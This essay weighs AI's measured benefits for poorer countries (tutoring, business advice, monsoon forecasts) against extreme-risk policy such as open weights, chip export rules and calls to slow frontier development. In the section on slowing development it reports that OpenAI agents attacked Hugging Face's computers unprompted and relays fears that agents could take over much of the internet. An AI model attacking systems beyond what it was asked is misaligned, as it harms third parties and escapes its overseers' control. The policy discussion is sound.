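In 2024, De Simone, Tiberti and colleagues tested an after-school English programme in Benin City, Nigeria (*From Chalkboards to Chatbots*). Over six weeks, first-year senior secondary pupils from nine public schools attended twelve 90-minute sessions in computer labs, where teachers guided them in using Microsoft Copilot, a chatbot that ran on OpenAI's GPT-4. About half of the eligible pupils wanted to join, and the researchers chose participants from them at random. Vota (2025), on the website ICTworks, puts the number of pupils at 800.

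Participants scored 0.23 standard deviations higher in English than pupils who had not been drawn. If scores follow a bell curve, that would lift an average pupil above about 59% of the comparison group. The gain on the whole test was larger, at 0.31 standard deviations, but the test also covered digital skills and knowledge of AI, where six weeks of using a chatbot gave participants an obvious advantage.

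The trial measured the combined effect of 18 hours of extra English, a teacher, a working computer and a chatbot. It did not isolate the chatbot's contribution, and the same teachers might have achieved some of the gain with the same hours and ordinary textbooks. The trial also does not show whether the gain lasted, or what would happen with the half of pupils who did not volunteer.

In Ghana, an AI tutor called Rori teaches mathematics by text message on basic phones, so pupils don't need a computer lab. According to the World Bank, two half-hour sessions a week over eight months produced nearly a year's worth of learning, at about $5 a pupil. Other schools would gain a lot for little money if they could repeat that result.

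### Small firms in Kenya

*The Uneven Impact of Generative AI on Entrepreneurial Performance*, by Otis, Clarke and colleagues, reports a five-month experiment with 640 Kenyan business owners. One group could consult a GPT-4 adviser over WhatsApp about any business problem, while the comparison group received a standard business guide.

The researchers found no clear average effect on revenue and profit. Owners whose businesses had been doing well beforehand gained just over 15%, while those whose businesses had been doing badly did about 8% worse. These subgroup results are less certain than the overall result, but the loss among the weakest firms is a serious warning for anyone planning to hand out such advisers as aid.

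The stronger and weaker owners asked similar questions and received similar advice. According to Otis and colleagues, the difference came from which suggestions the owners chose and how they carried them out. Suppose the adviser suggests both cutting prices and finding a cheaper supplier. An owner who knows her margins can see the price cut would ruin her, while a less experienced owner may try it. Better access would not solve this, because both groups already had access.

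### Monsoon forecasts for Indian farmers

Farmers can lose their seed if they sow just before a dry spell, but they lose part of the growing season if they wait too long. In 2025 India's agriculture ministry sent 38 million farmers AI-based forecasts of when the monsoon would begin. The forecasts came up to four weeks ahead of the rain, according to the University of Chicago's *Artificial Intelligence Is Helping Indian Farmers Adapt to Climate Change*.

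Good evidence supports the forecasting itself. *Decision-oriented benchmarking to transform AI weather forecast access* (2026) describes how researchers chose the programme's models. They tested how well each one predicted the start of rains that farmers could use, on data it had not trained on, rather than ranking the models by their average error across all kinds of weather. The 2025 forecasts also captured an unusual pause of several weeks in the monsoon's advance.

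Much less is known about what farmers gained. Agri Times' *Government Pilots AI-Based Local Monsoon Forecasting to Aid Kharif Sowing* reports government figures that 31% to 52% of farmers adjusted their planting decisions, for example by changing when they sowed or which crop they grew. These figures do not show whether harvests or incomes rose, or how many farmers would have changed their plans anyway.

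The best evidence of financial benefits comes from a separate experiment in the state of Telangana, where University of Chicago researchers gave farmers a monsoon forecast a month in advance. According to the World Bank, which presents the forecasts as a success for AI, some farmers raised their farm spending by as much as a third, while others made net savings of up to $560 each. The university attributes the benefit to having a long-range forecast. The result is therefore a reason to expect that accurate AI forecasts will benefit farmers financially, but it does not measure the effect of the 38 million messages.

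### Who uses AI

ChatGPT spread much faster than earlier technologies. When OpenAI launched it in November 2022, more than 70% of its traffic came from the United States, but within six months half came from middle-income countries. By 2025 most users of ChatGPT, Claude, DeepSeek and Gemini lived in developing countries, according to the World Bank.

That is partly because most people live there. Use per person is still very unequal, and the gap is widest for the poorest countries.

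| Country income group | Share of internet users who had adopted ChatGPT, April 2025 |
|---|---|
| High | nearly 25% |
| Upper-middle | 5.8% |
| Lower-middle | 4.7% |
| Low | 0.7% |

The table leaves out people with no internet connection, so it understates the gap. Okolo and Raji cite an estimate that 27% of people in low-income countries are online. If that is right, about two in every thousand people there had adopted ChatGPT. But the table counts only ChatGPT, and some people use other AI products.

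Microsoft estimated that in the first quarter of 2026, 17.8% of the world's working-age people used generative AI, which produces text, images and other content. It also estimated that the gap in use between rich and developing countries was still widening (Arab News, *AI use surges globally but rich-poor divide widens, Microsoft says*, 2026).

The gap looks smaller among businesses. In a World Bank survey, about a fifth of small firms in India, Jordan, Kenya, Mexico, Nigeria and Thailand had adopted AI chatbots, compared with a quarter in the United States. But the survey covered only formal firms with at least five employees, which leaves out the typical business in low-income and lower-middle-income countries, where more than half of workers are self-employed.

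### The steps between a model and a benefit

Even a capable AI model can't help a patient in rural Nigeria until several other things are in place, starting with electricity and an internet connection. In 2024, 32% of rural schools in sub-Saharan Africa lacked regular electricity and 68% lacked a consistent internet connection, so the tutoring programme in Benin City could not have run in most of them.

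People also need a device. Basic phones are more common than smartphones in many low-income countries, so a service that works by voice call or text message reaches more people than an app does. Some tools, such as Nuru, can work on a phone without a connection. Nuru was better than agricultural advisers at identifying disease from a leaf.

Language is a harder obstacle. Nearly 90% of ten-year-olds in sub-Saharan Africa cannot read and understand a simple text, and many adults also need a service they can speak to. In a 2026 comparison by the Gates Foundation, speech-recognition systems had error rates below 6% in English and above 60% in Yoruba, a major language of Nigeria. If a system wrongly transcribes most of a mother's description of her child's fever, it can't give her sound advice, however good its medical information is. Poor language support also makes a system harder to test for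 safety.

Even a system that understands the words may have learned from the wrong people. The World Bank gives several examples:

- A British model for sorting patients with suspected COVID-19 became much less accurate on data from Vietnam, where the patients were different.
- A tool that screens for diabetic eye disease rejected more than a fifth of the images nurses took, because the lighting in their clinics did not match its training data.
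- In Bangladesh, a system that used mobile phone records to find poor households for cash payments was less accurate than traditional methods.

If a government relied on the last of these, families who qualified for help would go without. Local data can fix some of these problems, but many governments keep their records in scattered PDF files, old computer systems and the memories of staff.

Staff also have to use the tool, and at Penda that took a lot of work. In the first month, clinicians with AI Consult left red warnings unresolved in about 35–40% of visits, about the same share as colleagues who could not see the warnings. Penda's managers watched clinicians at work, made the system respond in under three seconds, appointed colleagues as coaches and showed each clinician how they compared with the others. The share among clinicians with AI Consult then fell to about 20%. Korom and colleagues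 found no clear reduction in treatment errors in the first month, and the 13% reduction came only after the coaching began.

Finally, an AI tool needs maintenance after the pilot ends. Models become less accurate as diseases, prices or patients change, and staff who know the system leave. A donor's grant may cover the launch but not the fifth year of subscriptions and repairs. India planned for this by moving its monsoon forecasts to a national system run with its own weather and space agencies. A poorer state may have no such agencies. Of the 25 low-income countries, only Rwanda had published a national AI strategy by mid-2026.

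Failure at any one of these six obstacles can cancel a project's benefit. As an illustration, a project with an independent 80% chance of clearing each obstacle would clear all six only about a quarter of the time. This helps explain how thousands of pilots can produce so little evidence of benefit at scale.

### Jobs in exported services

AI can also take income away. Call centres, data processing and back-office work for foreign companies have created many jobs in India and the Philippines, and language models are becoming good at much of this work. According to the World Bank, one large online freelance platform reported that jobs outsourced to developing countries fell by 39% in 2025, especially in occupations that AI can easily replace.

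One platform's figures may not hold for the whole industry. Some studies suggest that AI could increase outsourcing by making workers more productive, and others find no measurable effect. Employment in developing countries has so far grown in the sectors most exposed to AI. But in India, monthly job postings fell for the white-collar occupations that AI can most easily take over, and entry-level workers were affected most. Total employment may be slow to reflect this decline, because a firm can stop hiring beginners long before it dismisses anyone.

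Generative AI could automate about 4.5% of jobs across low- and middle-income countries, compared with 14.2% in high-income countries. Farm labourers and street traders do little desk work that a chatbot could take over, which also limits the gains from AI. The jobs at risk are disproportionately important because knowledge-intensive services provide a growing share of middle-class work. A country could benefit from AI tutoring and still lose the office jobs its pupils hoped to get.

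### Forecasts of growth

The World Bank's *AI Offers Lifeline to Developing Economies in an Era of Weak Growth* (2026) says AI could let developing countries do in a decade what might otherwise take a century, if governments act quickly to close gaps in electricity, connectivity, skills and institutions. No trial has shown progress close to that speed.

The World Bank's growth figures are more modest. In the most optimistic scenario it cites, AI raises average potential growth in developing countries during the 2020s from 4.1% to 4.9% a year. After ten years, their economies would be about 8% larger than without the increase. In advanced economies, growth would rise from 1.2% to 3.6%, making them about 26% larger. AI could therefore make poor countries richer while slowing their progress in catching up with rich ones. If adoption and the mix of jobs stay on their present course, the bank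 expects the productivity gain in advanced economies to be more than double that in developing ones. Differences in adoption account for about two-thirds of that gap, so faster adoption could narrow it considerably.

The African Development Bank's figure of up to $1 trillion in added output in Africa by 2035 is also a projection. It assumes that AI spreads widely through African economies and that they acquire the data, computing power, skills, trust and capital to use it, most of which many African countries now lack. The figure is better read as an estimate of what Africa could gain if both assumptions hold than as a prediction, and it should not be added to the gains that researchers have measured.

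Smaller forecasts can also be mistaken for results. Korom and colleagues write that AI Consult would avert diagnostic errors in 22,000 visits a year at Penda. To get that number, they applied the difference they found in a sample of records to all 400,000 of Penda's annual visits. These are errors that doctors would find in the notes, and the later trial gives little reason to expect an equally large improvement in patients' health.

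### Whether the gains need newer models

None of the gains measured so far came from the frontier models of 2026. The pupils in Benin City and the business owners in Kenya used GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023. Penda chose GPT-4o partly for its speed, because a slower model that reasoned better would have advised busy clinicians too late. India's forecasts came from specialised weather models. Wider use of existing models could therefore deliver much of the benefit found in trials. The World Bank also concludes that developing countries do not need to build giant all-purpose models.

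A better model would also leave some of the main obstacles in place. It would not bring electricity to a school or make a clinician act on a sound warning. In Kano, when Abaluck and colleagues gave the model the symptoms the physician had noted, its feedback improved, but only enough to close a small part of the gap between the health workers' plans and the physicians'. A more capable model might do more, but nobody has tested one in those clinics.

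Existing systems fall short most clearly in Yoruba speech recognition. Better recognition may come from more recordings of Yoruba speakers and a model built specifically for the task, rather than from a larger general system. SEA-LION, a family of models for Southeast Asian languages, sometimes outperforms the largest global models in those languages.

However, trials take a year or more to run and publish, so the lack of measured gains from the newest models is weak evidence of what those models can do. Today's cheap models also depend on earlier frontier development. GPT-4 was among the most capable systems in the world when it was released, and local developers often adapt open models that large companies paid to train. According to the World Bank, the share of notable new models that are open has been falling since 2020. If frontier development slowed, clinics and schools could keep using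 their current models, but they would probably wait longer for cheaper and better ones.

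## Where the two aims compete for attention, money, access and time

Slowing frontier development is one way to reduce extreme risk, but it would probably make clinics and schools in poorer countries wait longer for better models. The two aims may also compete for ministers' attention and donors' money. When a developer or government restricts access to models or chips, it keeps them from harmless users as well as dangerous ones.

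### Whether talk of extinction distracts from present harms

In 2023, an editorial in *Nature* urged people to stop talking about "tomorrow's AI doomsday" when AI poses risks today. *Big bang, low bar*, which disputes the editorial, treats it as typical of critics who think existential risk gets too much attention. These critics worry that people can care about only so much at once, and that a dramatic but speculative danger draws concern away from harms people are suffering now. Some add that this suits technology companies, because a regulator who is busy with a future superintelligence has less time for the biased lending system that a company sells today.

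Hoes and Gilardi (2025) tested this "distraction hypothesis" in three online experiments with 10,800 people, reported in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*. They recruited 3,000 Americans in February 2024, 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons in May, and 4,800 more Americans in June. Some participants read five headlines with short introductions about AI as an existential threat, others read five about its immediate harms or five about its benefits, and a control group read none. Hoes and Gilardi used ChatGPT to rewrite real headlines in the style of the *New York Times* to keep the tone consistent across topics.

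Depending on the experiment, participants then rated how capable AI was of causing each kind of harm, how likely the harm was within ten years, and how large its impact would be. The table shows how the existential-risk headlines changed these ratings. Hoes and Gilardi had registered 69 hypotheses in advance. With so many tests, some results will look significant by chance, so the last column accounts for this.

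| What participants rated | Experiment | Scale | Change in rating | Significant after correction? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause existential harm | February | 1–5 | +0.28 | Yes |
| AI's capability to cause existential harm | June | 1–5 | +0.25 | Yes |
| AI's capability to cause immediate harm | February | 1–5 | +0.18 | Yes |
| AI's capability to cause immediate harm | June | 1–5 | +0.12 | No |
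| Likelihood of immediate harm | May | 1–10 | +0.36 | No |
| Likelihood of immediate harm | June | 1–10 | +0.07 | No |
| Impact of immediate harm | May | 1–10 | −0.42 | Narrowly not |
| Impact of immediate harm | June | 1–10 | +0.11 | No |

The headlines made people more worried about existential risk without consistently making them less worried about anything else. The only sign of distraction was the 0.42-point fall in May, which the larger June experiment did not reproduce. Participants in June thought AI was more capable of causing immediate harms than existential ones, and more likely to, whichever headlines they had read.

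This is good evidence of how newspaper readers react, but it can't show what happens inside governments. Participants rated each danger separately, so they could give both a nine out of ten, whereas a minister with one free hour or a summit with two days of sessions has to leave something out. Five headlines are also a much weaker influence than a year of meetings with famous scientists and company heads. And every participant lived in the United States or Britain, so the results are weak evidence about people elsewhere, such as a borrower in Lagos whose bank uses an imported credit model. In a University of Zurich announcement of the study, Hoes said only that discussion of long-term risks does not "automatically" come at the expense of alertness to present problems.

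*Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review of research on how people come to see AI as human-like, reaches a similar judgement. It treats the experiments as evidence against the idea that individuals get distracted, but leaves open the effect on institutional agendas, funding, expertise and regulators' attention. It also cites Domínguez Hernández and colleagues, who argue that influential governance agendas can make documented social, economic and environmental harms less visible.

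Even a study of governments could mislead if it looked only at shares. Suppose a ministry has four people working on AI, all of them on bias and fraud. Warnings about extinction persuade the finance minister to expand the team to twenty, with twelve working on extreme risk and eight on bias and fraud. The share working on bias and fraud has fallen from 100% to 40%, but the number has doubled. To judge whether the warnings reduced work on bias and fraud, a researcher would have to estimate how large the team would have grown without them.

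Leaders' statements in September 2026 give some hints about whether the two aims compete for attention. That month a former researcher at the AI company Anthropic put the chance that AI would wipe out humanity by 2030 at one in ten, and the company's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for slower development. At almost the same time the BRICS countries, a group that includes Brazil, India, China, South Africa and Ethiopia, issued a declaration that called AI an immense opportunity for growth and mentioned its risks only in general terms. The Irish Times' *West fears AI may kill us all* (2026) describes much of the world outside the West as more interested in getting access to AI than in whether it will end humanity. So alarm in rich countries did not dominate the BRICS declaration. In one speech, South Africa's president, Cyril Ramaphosa, backed Amodei's call for outside checks on AI companies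 and also said that AI could help reduce poverty.

A warning about catastrophe can also draw attention to other harms. The Mail & Guardian's *The case for United Nations leadership on AI* (2026), a South African opinion article, opens with Amodei's warning, then discusses the fraud, disinformation, cyberattacks and job losses that may fall disproportionately on Africa and the wider Global South. But speeches and newspaper articles take few resources to produce, and they don't show how officials divided their time.

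### Whether the two aims draw on the same money

Spending on AI safety is hard to compare with spending on AI for development because both are hard to separate from other spending. AI companies do much of the safety work themselves, and the engineers who stop a model from helping with weapons may also make it more reliable for paying customers. A donor that pays for an AI tool in a Kenyan clinic may record the grant as health spending, and most of the money may go on computers and staff training rather than on AI.

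The largest technology companies spend hundreds of billions of dollars a year on AI, mainly on data centres and their equipment. Shulman and Thornley's package for preventing catastrophes set aside at most $10 billion over ten years for AI safety and governance. That is up to $1 billion a year, less than 1% of what the companies spend. At $5 a pupil, $1 billion would pay for a year of the Ghanaian mathematics tutor Rori for 200 million children, if the cost per pupil stayed the same at that scale and the children had phones.

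Both aims cost little compared with building AI, but that does not make the money spent on building AI available for them. Investors put that money into data centres because they expect a return, and a charity can't redirect it. A government could tax some of it or require developers to pay for safety tests. If developers pay, the cost falls on their owners and customers rather than on aid budgets, and the two aims hardly compete for money.

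Governments usually fund AI safety from science or security budgets and projects in poorer countries from aid budgets, so closing an AI testing institute would not automatically send its money to clinics abroad. Aid also competes with much larger areas of spending than AI safety. In February 2025, the British government announced that it would cut aid from 0.5% to 0.3% of national income to pay for defence.

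Competition is more direct in philanthropy. Open Philanthropy, the grant-maker that Shulman has advised, has funded both global health and AI safety, and a dollar it gives to one is not available for the other. Some individual donors face the same choice, including people who first gave to poverty charities and later became worried about AI. But a software engineer who gives to AI safety because he fears for his own children might never have given to a clinic in Malawi. How much money one cause takes from the other depends on what donors would otherwise have funded, which their accounts don't show.

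The choice is hardest for a small state with one AI budget and a few specialists. It might reasonably spend almost everything on services such as crop-disease advice and rely on tests that richer countries have already paid for, provided those countries share the results.

### Why open-weight models help and also worry people

An open-weight model suits a poorer country well. A hospital can download it once, run it on its own machines without a subscription in dollars, and keep patients' records on site. No foreign company can raise the price or end the service. A university can adapt the model to a language that the developer ignored.

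Open weights have also become part of foreign policy. Many Chinese models are open-weight, while OpenAI and Anthropic keep their main models on servers they control. According to The Irish Times, Xi Jinping said at the BRICS summit that China would help establish an open-source AI community for the group, run training courses and support cooperation on large language models.

The same features remove a means of control, as Seger, Dreksler and colleagues (2023) explain in *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models*. A company that runs a model on its own servers can filter requests, watch for suspicious use and close accounts. Once it publishes the weights, anyone with enough skill can strip out the safeguards, and no known method reliably prevents this. People can also fine-tune the model, or train it further on examples they choose, which can give it dangerous abilities it lacked when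 the developer tested it. If the developer later finds a flaw and publishes a corrected version, criminals can keep using the old one.

Supporters of open models often compare them to ordinary software, where publishing the code lets thousands of volunteers find and fix faults. Seger and colleagues accept that openness has done much more good than harm in software, and that opening AI models brings outside scrutiny and spreads control of AI more widely. But they doubt that the comparison holds for very capable models, because finding out why a model behaves dangerously takes a lot of time and computing power, and fixing it is seldom as simple as correcting a line of code. They conclude that some future models will be too risky to publish, at least at first. In 2023 they thought that AI had arguably not yet reached that point for the most extreme risks.

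The dispute continued in the summer of 2026. According to the software developer Simon Willison, Anthropic said it had never advocated a ban on open-weight models, while calling for a crackdown on industrial-scale "distillation", which means training a model on the outputs of another developer's model. Anthropic sells access to closed models, so it has a commercial interest in both questions.

How much a closed model protects the public depends partly on how far open models lag behind it, which is usually months rather than years. If the lag is six months and a closed model acquires a dangerous skill in January, its safeguards can keep that skill from criminals until about July, when someone publishes an open model with the same skill. Six months may be enough to repair the software that criminals would have attacked, but probably not to prepare every country for a new kind of biological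 weapon.

The lag also shows how long people who depend on open models wait for a new benefit. But the benefits and the dangers can come from different models. The clinics and schools in the trials used models well behind the frontier of 2026, while the worst kinds of misuse probably require the most capable systems. Withholding only those systems' weights would therefore do little harm to such clinics and schools, though it could do more to a laboratory in Nairobi that wanted to use the newest models for drug research.

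### The American rules on chips

Chips are easier to control than model weights, which people can download and copy. The most advanced chips depend on American technology, so the United States can decide who receives them. But the same chips could train a dangerous model or run a speech-recognition service for Yoruba speakers.

The current American rules date from 19 November 2026 and mainly target a gap in the older controls. Chinese companies could not lawfully buy the best American chips, but they could apparently rent time on them in other countries. The National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) describes how Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand became some of the largest importers of AI chips as data centres there sold computing power to Chinese customers.

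The new rule, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), makes two changes that matter most here.

- A supplier needs a licence to send advanced chips to a data centre anywhere in the world if it knows that the centre will provide large amounts of computing power to companies from China or other restricted countries. The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026), citing TechCrunch, puts the threshold at the power of about 750 Nvidia H100 or H200 chips.
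- A supplier also needs a licence to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, where the bureau sees a higher risk that buyers will pass them on. Companies with headquarters in the United States are exempt if the shipments meet reporting requirements.

Sending chips to about 40 countries already required a licence, according to Legal 500's *'AI Diffusion' 2.0* (2026). Even with the five additions, a supplier needs no licence to send chips for an ordinary buyer to well over a hundred countries. The rule also formally ends the AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025, which would have created a worldwide licensing system but which the American government never enforced. The terms could change again, because the bureau is taking public comments until 19 January 2027, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026).

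None of the five added countries is low-income, and most of the poorest countries have more urgent problems than chip licences, such as unreliable electricity. But the restricted countries listed in Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026) include some very poor ones, such as Afghanistan, the Central African Republic, the Democratic Republic of the Congo, Eritrea and Haiti. They are restricted because of American arms embargoes, not because anyone expects them to build frontier AI. Few companies there are likely to want 750 advanced chips soon, but any that did would face the same control as a Chinese company.

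The exemption for American companies may matter more. An American cloud company can import chips into Indonesia without a licence, but an Indonesian competitor has to apply for one. Indonesian hospitals could still use AI through the American company's data centre, but more of the income would go abroad and the Indonesian government would have less say over the service.

The rule's effect on extreme risk is also hard to estimate. Its stated purpose is to protect American national security and foreign policy interests. It may slow some Chinese developers, but it doesn't make American developers more careful. Zeng and colleagues' objection that export controls make countries less willing to cooperate on safety applies here too. A supporter could answer that regulators would have fewer companies to supervise if fewer were able to train frontier models.

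### Ways to share access and keep some control

Governments and developers have options between publishing everything and keeping everything at home. One is to release a model in stages. A developer might first give the model to selected testers, then let the public use it through the company's servers, and publish the weights only after a year without serious problems. Publishing the weights comes last because nobody can reverse it. Seger and colleagues recommend staged release partly because a model that is too dangerous to publish now may become safe later, once society has better defences. Poorer users have to wait longer under this method, and it fails if a competitor publishes an equally capable model in the meantime. Testers may also miss what people could do with the weights after fine-tuning.

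With hosted access, people use a model over the internet while it stays on the developer's servers, so the developer can see misuse and act on it. In June 2026, Anthropic published an analysis of how criminals were using its model Claude in cyberattacks. Hosting had not prevented this misuse, but it had helped the company notice it. Poorer users often get less from hosting than richer ones, because someone has to pay for each request and a rural school without a steady connection can't use the service.

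They also depend on a foreign company and its government. According to Fortune (2026), Anthropic suspended its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models for several weeks that year to comply with American export controls, and OpenAI had to delay the full release of GPT-5.6 and divide access into restricted tiers. A hospital that had built its triage system around one of the suspended models would have needed a substitute immediately. It could prepare for this by keeping a backup, such as an older open-weight model, on its own computers.

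Governments can also attach conditions to chip sales, such as limiting who may use the chips and requiring the owner to report on its customers. Under the November rule, the United States decides case by case on applications for data centres with customers from restricted countries, and exporters and data centres must find out who ultimately owns their customers. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) describes an exception for the United Arab Emirates that covers deals involving only certain preapproved companies. Conditions like these allow some sales that a ban would stop, but they favour large buyers. A cloud company can hire lawyers to handle the paperwork, while a university that wants 50 chips for research may give up. An exemption for small orders would help the university, provided officials could stop smugglers from placing many small orders.

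The conditions here are meant only to make the sale itself less risky. A different kind would offer access as a reward for safety commitments.

### The calls to slow frontier development

On 28 July 2026, employees of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and other companies published a statement, "Pacing the Frontier". The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI* reported 1,134 signatures, and Willison later counted 1,324, including those of Amodei and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki. The signatories asked the American government to support an international effort to develop the technical and governance tools needed to control the pace of automated AI development. They wanted governments to be able to slow this development if necessary but, as The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* points out,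 did not ask for a pause.

In September, Amodei went further in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), saying that companies must improve their models more slowly. He gave two reasons. AI had begun to speed up the development of its successors, and that development could outrun people's ability to understand and control AI. And in July, a large group of OpenAI's agents, AI systems that carry out tasks on their own, had attacked the computers of another company, Hugging Face, without anyone asking them to. He feared that within six to twelve months a more capable group could take over much of the internet.

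Amodei proposed that independent evaluators work inside AI companies, that companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, and that democratic governments seek agreement with authoritarian ones. He thought that even "an extra year or two" could greatly reduce the danger if developers used it for safety research. He saw little sense in similar calls in 2023, because the models of that time were too weak for researchers to learn much about the risks from them.

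A slowdown on Amodei's terms would treat countries differently. He wants any global agreement to protect the lead of the United States and its allies, at least in the near term, and he supports limits on China's access to chips. China called the campaign a "Cold War tactic", according to TechRadar's *Why are US AI giants calling for 'Pacing The Frontier'*. Amodei also runs one of the leading companies, and a limit on progress could make it harder for newcomers to catch up. That is a reason to examine the details of his plan, though it does not make the danger less real.

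The delay might be much shorter than a year. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei rejected a pause as infeasible and undesirable. He suggested, among other rules, that developers wait 60 to 90 days before using a significantly better model to help build the next one. In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (2026), Lifland estimated the effect with a forecasting model from the AI Futures Project, a research group. If the wait applied to every improvement from January 2027, it would delay AI that can do nearly all office work by about three and a half to five months. These are middle estimates from very wide ranges. Lifland considers this far too little, because he thinks making the risk very small would take many years of slower development and an agreement with China.

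### The objection that delay costs lives

If AI can cure diseases, people will die while they wait for it. Amodei believes that AI could cure most major diseases within five to ten years, and writes that his father died of an illness for which a cure arrived a few years later. *Zpomalit AI je neetické, ale závodit bez pravidel také* ("Slowing AI is unethical, but so is racing without rules"), an opinion article in the Czech business newspaper Hospodářské noviny, argues that the poorest would bear a large part of the harm from slowing AI. It recommends spending enough on safety so that AI can advance as fast as possible.

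The article's main example is the tutoring trial in Benin City, where it says pupils learned in six weeks what takes others a year and a half to two years. The trial did not isolate the chatbot's contribution, which weakens the example. Slower frontier development from 2026 onwards would also leave the chatbot's 2023 model available, and the article says that even basic AI packages today are incomparably better than what those pupils used. For tutoring, bringing existing models to more schools is therefore more urgent than developing better ones.

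The objection is stronger for benefits that existing models can't provide, such as a new malaria drug that only a more capable system could help discover. Suppose, using invented figures, that AI tools save 100,000 lives a year in lower-income countries, and a fifth of that benefit needs models newer than today's. Delaying those models by a year would then mean 20,000 more deaths. Suppose the delay also reduces the chance of a catastrophe that would kill all 8 billion people. A reduction of 0.00025 percentage points, or one in 400,000, would save 20,000 lives on average, as many as the delay would lose.

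Someone who expects more from AI would reject the figure of 20,000 as too low. About 5 million children under five die each year. If advanced AI would eventually end those deaths, a one-year delay would let them continue for another year. The break-even point would then be 250 times higher, at about 0.06 percentage points, or one in 1,600. A delay postpones all later benefits, so the harm it does depends on how large those benefits eventually become as well as on what AI does this year.

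The table adds a four-month delay, which is within Lifland's range for the waiting period.

| Invented benefit that needs newer models | Delay | Lives lost | Cut in risk needed to break even |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20,000 lives a year | 1 year | 20,000 | 0.00025 points |
| 20,000 lives a year | 4 months | about 6,700 | 0.00008 points |
| 5 million lives a year | 1 year | 5 million | 0.06 points |
| 5 million lives a year | 4 months | about 1.7 million | 0.02 points |

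All four cuts in risk are small compared with some estimates of the danger. If the chance of catastrophe is one in ten, a delay that led to the loss of 5 million lives could be justified by removing less than a hundredth of the risk. If the chance is only one in 100,000, removing all of it would justify the loss of 20,000 lives but not 5 million. The table counts only people now alive, and including future generations would make the case for delay much stronger, for the reasons Bostrom gives.

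Nobody knows how much a delay would reduce the risk, because there is no record of AI catastrophes to go by. Amodei thinks one or two years of extra work could make a great difference, while Lifland expects the problem to take much longer to solve. A delay would achieve very little if developers spent it on other products. It could even increase the risk if only careful companies slowed down, because careless ones might then build the most dangerous systems first.

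The lost benefit is just as uncertain. Even the Penda trial found no clear improvement in patients' health, so there is no measured number of lives saved to take a fifth of. The share that needs newer models is also a guess, because researchers have not compared old and new models in the same clinics. The figure of 5 million is closer to an upper limit for young children than to a forecast. Many of these children die for lack of vaccines, clean water or a nurse, which a better model would not supply by itself. Child deaths may also fall for other reasons before any such model exists, leaving fewer for AI to prevent.

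A government can still learn from these calculations. It could ask those who propose a delay which models it would cover, how long it would last and what developers would do with the time. A rule that held back only the training of new frontier models, but left hospitals free to use and adapt existing ones, would avoid much of the harm from a delay. Those who object to the delay should be able to name the treatments or services that would arrive later and explain why today's models can't provide them.

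## Why each aim depends on the other

A rule that slowed frontier AI development would achieve little if companies could avoid it by training their models in a country that had not agreed to it. So a deal between the United States and China might not be enough to prevent a catastrophe. In *Can Apparent Bystanders Distinctively Shape an Outcome?*, Abungu, Malonza and Adan (2023) point out that most research on governing AI to prevent a catastrophe looks only at the United States, China and Europe, which they think is a mistake.

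They argue that countries such as India, Singapore and Brazil could affect extreme AI risk in four ways. These countries could host the computing power used to train a dangerous model. Their workers could supply the human feedback that shapes it, their programmers could adapt open models in dangerous ways, and their diplomats could strengthen or weaken international rules. None of the three is a low-income country, so each claim needs checking separately for poorer countries.

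### Where companies train their models

In 2023, four of India's supercomputers were among the world's 500 fastest, with the best in 75th place. Foreign companies could also rent space in local data centres. Abungu and colleagues cite an estimate that a centre needed at least 10 megawatts to train the most capable models of the time, and that between 325 and 1,400 centres worldwide were that large. Models can be trained far from their users because training, unlike running a chatbot service, does not require constant data exchange with them. Many developing countries also have cheap land and governments willing to offer tax breaks.

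Some of this evidence is weak. Abungu and colleagues infer that Amazon's South African data centre meets the size threshold because a 10-megawatt solar farm serves it, but a solar farm's peak output does not show how much power the centre uses. The threshold is also out of date, because companies now train their best models in much larger centres.

Most of the computing power is still elsewhere. In July 2026 the UN's scientific panel on AI reported that in 2025 the United States had 75% of the computing power in the 500 largest known AI clusters, and China had 15%. According to The Indian Express' *Why the UN’s first scientific report on AI wants governments to act*, the other 10% was in the rest of the world, which includes Europe, Japan and the Gulf states as well as India.

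But even a small share of the world's computing power can matter, as American officials recognised when they extended their chip controls to rented computing power in November 2026. A country with 1% could undermine a limit on training if that was enough to train one dangerous model.

Those controls also let the American government largely decide what countries such as Singapore and Brazil can host. Abungu and colleagues accept that American regulation is probably the main way to control American companies that train models abroad. They suggest that host governments help by inspecting data centres at random, heavily penalising companies that fail to report large training runs, and cooperating with American or international regulators. A government that owns a supercomputer could also make users pause training if a model shows dangerous abilities. India and Malaysia could use these measures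 now, but most low-income countries have no data centre large enough to inspect.

### The people who rate and adapt models

Developers often train language models with human feedback. People compare several answers to the same question and choose the best. A second model learns to predict their choices, and the developer trains the original model to give answers that the second model scores highly. Abungu and colleagues argue that this feedback work gives some poorer countries a part in shaping how AI behaves, because companies send much of it to places with low wages. OpenAI hired Sama, a San Francisco company with workers in Kenya, Uganda and India, to label data that would help make its models less harmful. Sama reportedly paid labellers in Kenya about $13 to $16 a day.

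It was never clear how much developers depended on these workers. For one important study, OpenAI recruited its 40 labellers through platforms with freelancers worldwide, while Anthropic used workers in the United States for one of its own. Abungu and colleagues also foresaw that AI feedback might replace some human feedback. Developers now train models partly on mathematics and programming tasks, whose answers software can check without a human rater. They publish little about how much human feedback they still buy or where it comes from, so outsiders cannot tell how much the frontier models of 2026 depend on it. Even if Kenyan raters were essential today, their government would gain little influence while companies could move the work to another country.

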